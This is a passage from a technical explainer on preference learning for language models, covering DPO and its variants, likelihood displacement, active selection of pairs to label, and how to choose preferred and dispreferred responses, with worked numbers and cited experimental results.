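The paper's introduction gives 71% for the Reddit summaries, but its table of results gives 64%. Sampling error over 1,024 posts is far too small to explain either figure. Training adds more uncertainty, because runs varied considerably and repeating one with human labels was expensive. On the same Reddit task, a policy trained with 60,000 labels lost on 60% of posts to one trained with 30,000. Since doubling the labels can appear to do that much harm, a single result of 64% is only moderate evidence for online collection, though the similar result on news summaries strengthens it.

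The style tasks show that a reward model can still work after a large shift in responses. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that these tasks needed little data because language models can learn to recognise sentiment from very few examples. A reward model that already represents the relevant quality can recognise it in unfamiliar text. Judging whether a summary is accurate is harder, and the offline policy often wrote inaccurate ones.

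Online collection was also hard to run. A bug in sampling, reward modelling or policy training could stop the whole system, and by the time the labelling firm identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have been trained on some of that worker's labels. Ziegler and colleagues recommended working in batches instead, repeatedly labelling responses from the current policy, training the reward model, and then training the policy with the reward model fixed. According to *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024), Llama 2 and early Claude models used human labels collected in weekly batches.

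Yang and colleagues tested repeated rounds of DPO on Llama 3 8B, using an existing reward model instead of human labellers. Before each round, they sampled new responses from the current policy, so the data stayed on-policy. Three rounds with 5,000 labelled pairs each gave a better policy than one round that used all 30,000 prompts. But the three-round version also discarded the half of the pairs on which the policy's preference was clearest, so fresh responses may not explain the whole difference. When they picked pairs at random instead, performance improved for a round or two and then fell.

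They also tried using more of the prompts in early or late rounds. With 15,000, 10,000 and 5,000 prompts in successive rounds, the final policy beat GPT-4's responses 13.5% of the time, as judged by GPT-4. Equal rounds gave 13.1%, and the reverse order gave 12.1%. This could be because an early improvement raises the quality of all later responses. But equal rounds did slightly better when judged by the reward model, so the evidence for using more prompts early is weak.

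On-policy responses had no consistent advantage for testing reward models. Wen and colleagues built each test set from one model's responses and measured how well a reward model's accuracy on that set predicted the quality of the policy being trained, Llama 3 8B.

| Source of test responses | Correlation, best-of-n | Correlation, PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.644 | 0.648 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.680 | 0.580 |
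| Qwen2 7B | 0.680 | 0.603 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.703 | 0.527 |
| Mixture of models in RewardBench | 0.753 | 0.610 |

Llama's own responses gave the highest correlation for PPO and the lowest for best-of-n. The stated uncertainty on most of these correlations is about 0.04, so several of the differences are too small to distinguish from noise.

On-policy data can also lack a useful contrast, as in the egg example. If the current policy hedges in every response, comparing its responses can't show whether hedging is good, so more of these comparisons wouldn't correct an early mistake about hedging. Responses from an older policy or another model supply the missing contrast, but some of their labels will concern differences that the current policy never produces. Training on all the labels collected so far, as Ziegler and colleagues did, keeps some of the older contrasts in the data while new labels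 cover the current policy's responses.

### Choosing which pairs to label

A language model can write eight responses for much less than it costs to have a person read them. The developer can therefore sample many responses and pay for labels on only a few pairs, a practice known as active learning. (Choosing pairs from responses that already have scores is a separate problem.)

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a label provides p(1 − p) units of information about the gap between two responses' scores, where p is the probability that the first response wins. This is 0.25 when the scores are equal and 0.045 when they differ by 3 points, so a label provides over five times as much information about the gap when the scores are equal.

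Yang and colleagues applied this idea within each prompt. They sampled eight responses, which form 28 pairs, and used the policy's DPO scores to find the pair with the smallest predicted gap. They labelled only that pair, so the labeller read no more than if they had sampled two responses. Policies trained on these pairs consistently did better than policies trained on random pairs, which did better than those trained on pairs with the largest gap. The starting policy predicted 55% of the labels correctly on the smallest-gap pairs and 63% on the largest-gap pairs, so the smallest-gap labels did contain more information that was new to the policy.

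Selecting across prompts had a similar effect. Training on the 15,000 pairs with the smallest predicted gaps gave a better policy than training on all 20,000. Unlike the results of Wen and colleagues, this is evidence about training, but it doesn't show how many responses people should rank, because Yang and colleagues never labelled more than one pair per prompt.

A small predicted gap is an imperfect guide to what needs a label, because the prediction may already be precise. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, combine the predicted gap with its uncertainty. For each unlabelled pair they compute a confidence interval for the score gap, and they label the pair whose interval would have to shrink most to exclude zero. If the interval is the predicted gap Δ plus or minus D, that amount is D − |Δ|. Suppose three pairs are available:

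| Pair | Predicted gap Δ | Uncertainty D | Interval | D − \|Δ\| |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 to 5.0 | −1.0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | −0.6 to 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 to 0.4 | 0.2 |

Selecting the pair with the greatest uncertainty gives pair 1, although the winner is already clear. Selecting the pair with the smallest gap gives pair 3, although the prediction is already quite precise. Zhao and Jun's rule gives pair 2.

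They prove that their rule can need far fewer labels than labelling the most uncertain pair each time. Suppose there are d unrelated pairs, one with a small true gap ε and the rest with a gap of 1. Labelling the most uncertain pair takes on the order of d/ε² labels to identify every winner, because it spreads the labels almost evenly across the pairs. Their rule takes on the order of d + 1/ε², because it stops labelling each pair once the winner is clear. With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, these come to 10,000 and 200 labels, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

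Zhao and Jun tested the rule on Anthropic's human-labelled helpfulness and harmlessness data. The software chose 50 pairs at a time, revealed their labels and updated the reward model. The researchers repeated the whole process 50 times. The reward model predicted held-out labels more accurately with their rule than with any of five alternatives, including random choice. A standard method that aims for broad coverage of the features did well early and then levelled off, while choosing pairs with the smallest predicted gap started slowly and nearly caught up. The new rule behaves like the coverage method while uncertainty is high everywhere, and like the smallest-gap method once uncertainty has fallen.

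The trained reward models then picked the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models judged the picks. On average, both judges favoured the new rule over every alternative at all three label budgets. Its lead over the broad-coverage method was small, and some of the confidence intervals included zero. The researchers trained only the reward head on top of a fixed Gemma 2 model, so it is unclear how well the confidence intervals would work if the features changed during training, as they usually do.

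The rule is also designed only to predict the winner of every pair. It would collect no more labels for pair 1, even though the gap there could be anywhere from 1 to 5. Under a KL penalty with β = 1, gaps of 1 and 5 multiply the reference model's odds by 2.7 and 148, respectively. In the example with 100 pairs, about half of the 200 labels go to the near-tie, where the better response wins only 52.5% of the time and choosing the wrong one loses a tenth of a point.

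People also make the most mistakes on close pairs, so Sun and colleagues recommended pairs that are further apart. The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because a poorly trained reward model can give similar scores to two responses that a person can easily tell apart, and labels on those pairs are the most valuable. When a pair is close for people too, they are likely to take longer to label it, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they counted every pair as equally expensive.

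## How do the labels train a policy without a separate reward model?

A developer can also train the policy directly on labelled pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived a loss for this in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO). They started from the usual method's two assumptions, that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the best policy has the highest average reward after the KL penalty. DPO needs only the policy and the fixed reference model, whereas InstructGPT's training also needed a reward model and a value function. DPO generates no responses during training, so it runs much like supervised fine-tuning.

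### Deriving the loss

The earlier derivation of the best policy under a KL penalty, π*, also gives each score in terms of that policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The total Z(x) is too large a sum to compute, but the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two scores:

$$r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}$$

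The two β log Z(x) terms cancel because both responses answer the same prompt. If the prompts were different, an unknown difference between the two terms would remain.

The last step is to replace the unknown π* with the policy being trained, π_θ, where θ stands for the network's parameters. Inserting the difference into the Bradley–Terry loss gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

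Rafailov and colleagues call $\hat r(x,y)=\beta\log(\pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x))$ the implicit reward. It is positive when the policy generates a response more often than the reference model does.

In the earlier example with β = 1, the scores of A and B were 2 and 1, and the best policy changed their probabilities from 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.405 and 0.595. The implicit rewards are therefore log(0.405/0.2) = 0.70 and log(0.595/0.8) = −0.30. Both are lower than the original scores by β log Z(x) = 1.30, so the gap between them is still 1. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, for any scores, exactly one of the versions that differ only by a prompt offset has the form of an implicit reward. The offset comes from the requirement that probabilities add up to 1, not from the labels, so implicit rewards are no easier to compare across prompts than a reward model's scores.

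### One update in numbers

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Suppose a labeller preferred A (six minutes, then cold water) to D (twelve minutes), β is 0.1, and training is already under way:

| Response | Log-probability under reference model | Log-probability under policy | Difference | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, preferred | −24.0 | −22.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
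| D, dispreferred | −6.0 | −7.0 | −1.0 | −0.1 |

The gap between the implicit rewards is 0.3, so the predicted probability of the label is σ(0.3) = 0.574 and the loss is 0.554. At the start of training, the policy is identical to the reference model, so the loss is 0.693 for every pair. D is still far more probable than A because it is much shorter. The pair counts as correctly ordered anyway, because the loss compares each response's probability under the policy only with that same response's probability under the reference model.

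The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w)\big)\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l|x)\big]$$

Gradient descent moves the parameters in a direction that makes the preferred response more probable and the dispreferred one less probable. The step is scaled by a weight that grows with the probability that the implicit rewards give to the opposite label. In the example, the weight is 0.1 × 0.426 = 0.043. If the implicit rewards had put D ahead by 3, the weight would be 0.095. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler method without this weight could make the model's text degenerate.

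### Rankings and several dispreferred responses

The appendix to *Direct Preference Optimization* extends the derivation to rankings. Every fraction in the Plackett–Luce model compares responses to one prompt, so Z(x) cancels in each of them. With the responses numbered from best to worst,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}=-\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\log\frac{e^{\hat r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{\hat r(x,y_j)}}$$

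If β is 0.5 and the log-ratios for A, B, C and D are 4, 2, 0 and −2, the implicit rewards are 2, 1, 0 and −1. The loss is then 1.161, as it was for a reward model with those scores.

Sometimes a developer knows only which response is best, or has one correct solution to a problem and several wrong ones. Keeping just the first term of the sum gives a loss for one preferred and several dispreferred responses. The alternative is to pair the preferred response with each of the others and average the ordinary DPO losses. Suppose the labeller picks A when the implicit rewards of A, B, C and D are 1, 1, −1 and −3. Before multiplication by β, the pushes on the log-probabilities are:

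| Response | First term of Plackett–Luce | Three pairs, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| A, preferred | +0.536 | +0.212 |
| B | −0.464 | −0.167 |
| C | −0.063 | −0.040 |
| D | −0.009 | −0.006 |

Both losses concentrate on the dispreferred response with the highest implicit reward, the first slightly more than the second. This is useful when all the dispreferred responses are wrong and the policy is most likely to make one particular mistake. It is less desirable in the egg example, because B is correct and only a little less helpful than A.

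### How both probabilities can fall

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. Training can widen the gap by raising the preferred response's probability or by lowering the other's, and it can even lower both, provided the dispreferred one falls further. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, plot the loss for a reference model that gives the preferred response a probability of 0.4 and the dispreferred one 0.1. With β = 1, two very different policies have the same loss:

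| Policy | Preferred | Dispreferred | All other responses | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| First policy | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.288 |
| Second policy | 0.20 | 0.017 | 0.783 | 0.288 |

The second policy generates the preferred response half as often as the reference model did. The lost probability goes to responses that nobody labelled. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred responses' probability during such training. It is harmless if the responses that become more likely are just as good.

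The preferred response can become less probable even though part of the gradient pushes its probability up, because both responses share the same network and lowering one can also lower the other. Razin and colleagues demonstrate this with responses of a single token. The output layer computes each token's raw score from the hidden state as a reward head does, but with a separate list of weights for each token. Training changes the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's weights minus the dispreferred token's weights.

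Suppose the hidden state has just two numbers, and the weights are (2, 1) for "No", (3, 0) for "Never" and (−2, 1) for "Yes". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden state in the direction (−1, 1). A full step changes the raw scores by −1 for "No", −3 for "Never" and +3 for "Yes". If these are the only tokens, the probabilities might change as follows:

| Token | Before | After |
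|---|---|---|
| No | 0.85 | 0.237 |
| Never | 0.10 | 0.004 |
| Yes | 0.05 | 0.760 |

The odds of "No" over "Never" have risen from 8.5 to about 63, as the label requires, but the model now usually answers "Yes". This happens because "No" and "Never" are similar. What they share cancels in the subtraction, and the remaining direction happens to favour "Yes".

For longer responses, the hidden states along the way matter too. Razin and colleagues add up the hidden states from which the model predicts each token, giving one total for the preferred response, $H_w$, and one for the dispreferred response, $H_l$. Their similarity measure, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score, is

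$$\mathrm{CHES}=H_w^{\top}H_l-\lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's probability.

A different argument applies when the preferred responses look like typical samples from the reference model, for instance because the developer has just fine-tuned it on them. The average of log(π_θ/π_ref) over the reference model's samples is the negative of a KL divergence, so it can't be positive. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes this argument, along with an analysis in which DPO moves probability from most responses to the one that was already most probable. The KL argument can't be the whole explanation, since Razin and colleagues also observed displacement in models that had not undergone supervised fine-tuning.

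### Experiments on displacement

Razin and colleagues used DPO to train three models to respond to a statement with one token indicating agreement or disagreement. They trained on one prompt at a time, repeated each run with ten prompts, and averaged the largest drop in the preferred token's probability.

| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
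|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | yes, in other spellings |

The last row shows a large but harmless displacement, because the model still answers yes. In the other three rows, some of the probability moved to tokens with a different or opposite meaning.

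They then tested whether displacement could damage a model's safety. For each unsafe prompt, they sampled two responses from a model already trained to refuse such requests, and labelled refusals as preferred. In over 70% of pairs both responses were refusals, so a separate reward model chose between them. After DPO on these pairs, Llama 3 8B Instruct refused 33.4% of the training prompts, down from 74.4%, and Gemma 2B IT refused 54.8%, down from 80.5%. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. The training aimed only at refusal, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the fall.

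Displacement also occurs with ordinary preference data, and *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports it on both training and test pairs. But Razin and colleagues point out that DPO often improves general instruction-following, which suggests displacement is often harmless there. On tasks with few correct responses, the lost probability is more likely to go to an incorrect response. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists four earlier studies in which DPO tended to weaken performance in mathematics and reasoning.

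### Remedies

Most remedies add something to the loss that depends on the preferred response's probability by itself. One adds the supervised fine-tuning loss, −α log π_θ(y_w|x). Another, DPO-Positive (DPOP), subtracts a penalty from the gap whenever the preferred response becomes less probable than it was under the reference model. Cho and colleagues propose Bounded-DPO, which replaces the policy's probability for the dispreferred response with a mixture:

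$$\pi_{\mathrm{mix}}(y_l|x)=\lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l|x)+(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)$$

With λ = 0.5, this mixture can never fall below half the reference probability, so making the dispreferred response ever rarer has a limited effect on the loss. These are the losses for the policies in the earlier example, with α = 1 and a DPOP penalty weight of 5:

| Loss | Reference model | First policy (preferred response rises) | Second policy (both fall) |
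|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.693 | 0.288 | 0.288 |
| DPO plus fine-tuning loss | 1.609 | 0.799 | 1.897 |
| DPOP | 0.693 | 0.288 | 2.457 |
| Bounded-DPO | 0.693 | 0.405 | 0.773 |

The second policy scores worse than the reference model under all three remedies. However, the DPOP loss can still fall without the preferred response becoming more likely. If the preferred response's probability stays at 0.2 while the dispreferred one's falls to one in a million, the loss drops to 0.0006. The Bounded-DPO loss stays at 0.693 however rare the dispreferred response becomes, and improves only if the preferred response becomes more likely. Cho and colleagues prove that if the loss never increases during training, the preferred response keeps at least 1 − λ times its reference probability. Their proof covers one pair per prompt.

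The added fine-tuning loss comes to dominate training because its weight, α, stays fixed while DPO's weight shrinks as the gap grows. When Cho and colleagues trained a small Qwen model for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback, DPO lowered the probabilities of both responses. All three remedies raised the preferred response's probability, but the fine-tuning term pushed it towards 100% and moved the model far from the reference.

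Cho and colleagues also tested the finished models on IFEval, which checks whether responses follow explicit instructions, and on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

| Loss | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO plus fine-tuning loss | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| DPOP | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

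Bounded-DPO has the best score in every column, but it beats DPO by at most 2.5 points. Each score comes from one training run, and IFEval has only 541 prompts, so its sampling error is nearly two points. The evidence that Bounded-DPO produces a better model is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it prevents displacement.

Keeping the preferred responses' implicit reward from falling doesn't guarantee that it rises. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), DPO with a fine-tuning term kept that reward between −0.07 and 0.05, while the dispreferred responses' reward fell to −14.2. Almost all of the gap between the two came from making the dispreferred responses less likely.

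*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) instead changes the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first pass through the data, 35.6% kept losing probability through the fourth pass under DPO, compared with 1.6% under the new method, SquaredPO. In another setting, the figures were 99.6% and 4.2%. *ACPO* (2026) puts most of the pressure on the dispreferred response. In a model that handles images and text, it kept the preferred response's implicit reward near 10, while under DPO the reward fell to about 2. Because 2 is still positive, the preferred responses ended up more probable under DPO than under the reference model.

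Changing the data can work better than changing the loss. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of their refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. This raised refusal rates more than training on the full dataset with an added fine-tuning loss. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but refusal rates fell when they kept more. Discarding at least 85% of the labels is wasteful when people supplied them.

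Developers can at least watch for displacement. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) tried 16 DPO configurations and found that the sign of the preferred response's implicit reward was a better guide to choosing a model than the reward gap or the accuracy on pairs.

### IPO: a finite target for the gap

On a pair with only one label, DPO, like a reward model, can always lower its loss by widening the gap, whatever the value of β. Azar and colleagues proposed IPO (identity preference optimization) in 2024 to prevent this kind of overfitting. Write h for the preferred response's log-ratio minus the dispreferred response's. In the form used by Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, the loss is

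$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\left(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

The square replaces the logistic function and gives the gap a target. With β = 0.1 the target is 5, so training multiplies the odds of the preferred response over the other by e⁵, or 148, and then stops. If a share p of labellers prefer A, the value of h that minimizes each loss is:

| Share preferring A | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
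| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.731 | 10 | 2.3 |
| 0.9 | 22 | 4 |
| 1 | Infinite | 5 |

IPO drops the assumption that the log-odds of a label equal a difference in scores. Its loss still depends only on the gap, so IPO doesn't prevent displacement, which Razin and colleagues observed with it too.

### KTO: good and bad responses without pairs

A user who clicks a thumbs-up button judges one response, with no second response to compare it with. KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization), which Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains on such labels. The name refers to the psychologists' theory that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Leaving out optional weights that balance the two kinds of example, the losses are

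$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{good}}=1-\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}-\beta z_0\right),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{bad}}=1-\sigma\left(\beta z_0-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right)$$

Here z₀ is an estimate of the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. With a single response, Z(x) does not cancel, so KTO uses z₀ as the reference point instead. With z₀ = 1, β = 0.1 and the log-ratios from the worked update, the loss is 0.475 if A is marked good and 0.450 if D is marked bad.

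DPO changes the policy most when a label contradicts a confident prediction, while KTO changes it most when the prediction is uncertain and less as confidence grows, whether or not the label agrees. This limits the damage from careless labels but also makes confident mistakes slow to correct. A developer can use preference pairs for KTO by marking the preferred response as good and the other as bad, but if a labeller preferred C to D, KTO would then treat C as a good response even though it is unhelpful.

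### SimPO: no reference model

SimPO (simple preference optimization) removes the reference model, which saves memory and computation. Its reward is β times the average log-probability per token, written a(y) here:

$$a(y)=\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y|x)}{|y|},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[a(y_w)-a(y_l)\big]-\gamma\Big)$$

|y| is the number of tokens in a response and γ is a margin by which the preferred response has to lead. If A has 20 tokens and D has 4, the policy's log-probabilities of −22 and −7 become −1.10 and −1.75 per token. With β = 2 and γ = 0.5, the loss is −log σ(0.8) = 0.371. Without dividing by length, A would trail D by 15 just because it has more tokens.

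*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) shows that most of this loss follows from a derivation like DPO's. The objective rewards entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability, instead of penalizing distance from a reference model. The best policy is then proportional to exp(r/β), and Z(x) cancels as before. The length division and the margin don't follow from the derivation, but are practical additions that partly substitute for the reference model.

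Çağatan and Akgün also used the entropy objective for reinforcement learning with a reward model on Reddit summaries. At a learning rate that worked with a KL penalty, models of all three sizes learned to exploit the reward model. At lower rates, the smallest and largest models trained stably, but the middle one never beat its supervised starting point. These were single runs, but they suggest that SimPO can work without a reference model partly because it trains on a fixed set of responses.

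### Do the variants beat DPO?

Li compared post-training methods on Qwen 2.5 models, using GSM8K problems and preference pairs generated by the models themselves. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved. SGRPO is a form of GRPO, which generates new responses throughout training.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 75.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0 | 54.4 | 76.4 |
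| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | Not run |

The ranking of methods changes with model size. SimPO is the worst trained method at 1.5B and the best at 7B. At 1.5B, Li also trained 19 alternatives to DPO, including DPOP, with five random seeds each. None was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse. But with so few seeds and a correction for 19 tests, the experiment could miss real gains. The best alternative, ORPO, which builds supervised fine-tuning into its loss, scored 4.1 points above DPO, but the difference was not significant.

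SimPO's poor results may partly reflect its settings. Li set β to 0.1, as for DPO, and the margin to 0.5. Because SimPO averages over tokens, clearing that margin requires the preferred response's tokens to be about 148 times as probable, on average, as the other's. The test also rewarded correct formatting, not only correct arithmetic, and on a harder mathematics test the spread between five methods at 1.5B parameters shrank from 19.3 points to 0.5. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) also found that IPO, KTO and two other variants didn't consistently beat DPO at writing product reviews in a user's style.

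### DPO or a reward model?

If the reward model and the policy can represent the same preferences exactly, the two routes lead to equally good policies in theory. According to work reviewed in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025), a reward model that can't represent the true reward passes its errors on to the policy, while DPO does worse when the policy network can't represent the best policy. A reward model may also need fewer labels if the reward is simpler than the policy. For example, recognising a correct cooking time for eggs is easier than writing a good answer about them.

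The original experiments favoured DPO. On the Reddit summaries labelled for Stiennon and colleagues, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to the human-written summary 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO with a reward model. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, DPO's win rate was 36% and PPO's was 26%.

PPO may have done worse than DPO because of how Rafailov and colleagues ran it. In their test on film reviews, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO received the true reward. Reward model error can't explain that result, so PPO must have been optimizing poorly. A later study described in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* found that PPO consistently beat DPO on benchmarks when PPO used large batches, normalized advantages and a slowly updated reference model.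 Cho and colleagues cite three studies from 2024 in which DPO did worse than conventional RLHF. DPO can also be hard to run. Çağatan and Akgün couldn't reproduce its published results on Anthropic's dialogue data, where their DPO models failed to beat supervised fine-tuning and varied widely between runs.

Li more recently studied a slightly different question. SGRPO beat DPO by 8.9 points with a 1.5B model but trailed it by 1.5 points with a 0.5B model. SGRPO trained on fresh responses while DPO used a fixed set of pairs, so the 8.9-point lead can't be attributed to reward modelling alone.

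DPO is therefore a reasonable choice when the labelled responses resemble the policy's own and the developer doesn't have the resources to tune reinforcement learning. A reward model is more useful when the policy will move far from those responses, or when there are many more prompts than labels, because it can score new responses to prompts that no labeller has seen.

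## Which sampled responses should become the preferred and dispreferred pair?

A developer with a reward model or a language model judge can score any number of responses without buying more human labels. DPO still trains on pairs, so the developer has to choose which responses to each prompt to pair. The "preferred" response in each pair is then the one a model scored higher, with the model's scores used in place of human judgments.

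### Pairing the highest with the lowest

The usual recipe samples a few responses, scores them, and pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. In *LLM-jp-4*, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) used a version of this recipe to train two models for Japanese and English. For each prompt, they sampled four responses from the model they were about to train. A judge model, gpt-oss-120b, scored each response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness or, on safety prompts, from 1 to 5 for safety. If several responses tied for the highest score, they picked one at random as the preferred response. If several tied for the lowest, they kept up to two as dispreferred responses.

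The team then kept a helpfulness pair only if its higher score was above 6 and the two scores differed by at least 2. Without the minimum score, the best of four bad responses would become an example to follow. The team also discarded pairs in which one final answer had more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other, to keep length from deciding the comparison. This left 154,561 pairs for the smaller, 8-billion-parameter model.

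Suppose the judge scores the four egg responses 9, 7, 4 and 2. The recipe pairs A with D, and the scores pass both tests. But A has 20 tokens and D has 4, so the length filter discards the pair, leaving no pair from this prompt. If C had also scored 2, the recipe would have paired A with both C and D. The pair of A and C would have passed the length filter because C has about 16 tokens.

### More samples can make the pairs worse

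The best of 200 responses is usually better than the best of four. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested whether sampling more responses therefore improves training. It used instruction-tuned and base versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and the researchers fine-tuned the base versions themselves. They took prompts from UltraFeedback, scored the responses with an open reward model called ArmoRM, and trained with DPO. They evaluated the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges responses to 805 questions against those of a reference model. The main measure was the length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's tendency to favour long responses.

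These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct when the highest-scoring response was paired with the lowest:

| Responses sampled per prompt | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| No DPO training | 23.75% |
| 2 | 31.86% |
| 5 | 45.23% |
| 20 | 46.88% |
| 60 | 42.98% |
| 200 | 43.11% |
| 400 | 42.01% |

Going from two samples to five helped a great deal, but going beyond 20 made the policy worse. The Llama base model's results fluctuated without a clear trend, and both Mistral models' results eventually declined.

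To find out which response in the pair was responsible, Xiao and colleagues sampled 200 responses per prompt and calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each prompt's scores. They picked seven responses: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those with scores closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. Seven responses form 21 pairs, so they built 21 datasets for each model and trained 84 policies.

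In most cases, the best pair was a response near μ + 2σ and one near μ − 2σ. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a win rate of 48.18% with this pair. Xiao and colleagues report a gain of about 3 points, which is relative to the usual recipe on five samples. The gain was 5 points over pairing the highest and lowest of the same 200 samples. A narrow pair at the top, μ + 2σ over μ + σ, gave a win rate of only 34.63%.

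They repeated 11 of the pairings with 400 samples per prompt:

| Dispreferred response | Preferred: highest | Preferred: μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 42.01% | 39.35% |
| μ − 2σ | 49.09% | 50.71% |
| μ − σ | 48.27% | 48.41% |
| μ | 48.21% | 46.79% |
| μ + σ | 42.32% | 35.15% |
| μ + 2σ | 28.42% | Not applicable |

With the highest-scoring response as the preferred one, any dispreferred response from μ − 2σ up to the mean gave nearly the same result in the table, although the paper emphasizes μ − 2σ. The differences within that range are smaller than the sampling error, which is nearly 2 points for 805 questions. Using the lowest-scoring response or one well above the mean as the dispreferred response gave clearly worse results.

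### Why the lowest response is a poor choice

If scores are normally distributed, the lowest of 5 responses is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 200 is 2.75 below it. The response closest to two standard deviations below the mean (μ − 2σ) is about the fifth-lowest of the 200. Skipping the few lowest-scoring responses was therefore enough to gain 5 points.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the damage to overfitting. Pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest produced the lowest training loss but not the best policies. They also argue that the gap between the highest and lowest scores grows with the number of samples, which saturates the logistic function and leaves little to learn from. This argument is incomplete because the DPO loss uses implicit rewards rather than the reward model's scores, and the implicit rewards are zero for every response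 at the start of training, however far apart the scores are.

A simpler explanation is that the worst of 200 responses often has an obvious defect, such as breaking off early. The policy can learn to tell such a response from a good one without learning much about quality, and it rarely generated such responses to begin with. Extreme scores are also more likely to reflect the reward model's errors.

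The researchers then proposed a method that keeps the highest-reward response of all the samples as the preferred one but uses the lowest-reward response of five chosen at random as the dispreferred one. They describe the latter as an approximation of μ − 2σ, although the lowest of five is usually closer to μ − σ. Performance rose for all four models as the number of samples grew from 5 to 200, apart from a slight drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct between 100 and 200. With a different reward model, performance rose and then levelled off.

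The extra samples improved results modestly. Xiao and colleagues' best DPO policy in a comparison with earlier work reached 49.1% with 400 samples per prompt, while their own run with five samples reached 45.2%. The SimPO paper had already reported 48.2% for DPO on the same model with five samples, so differences in training setup matter about as much as sampling 80 times as many responses.

### A formula for what the pairs teach

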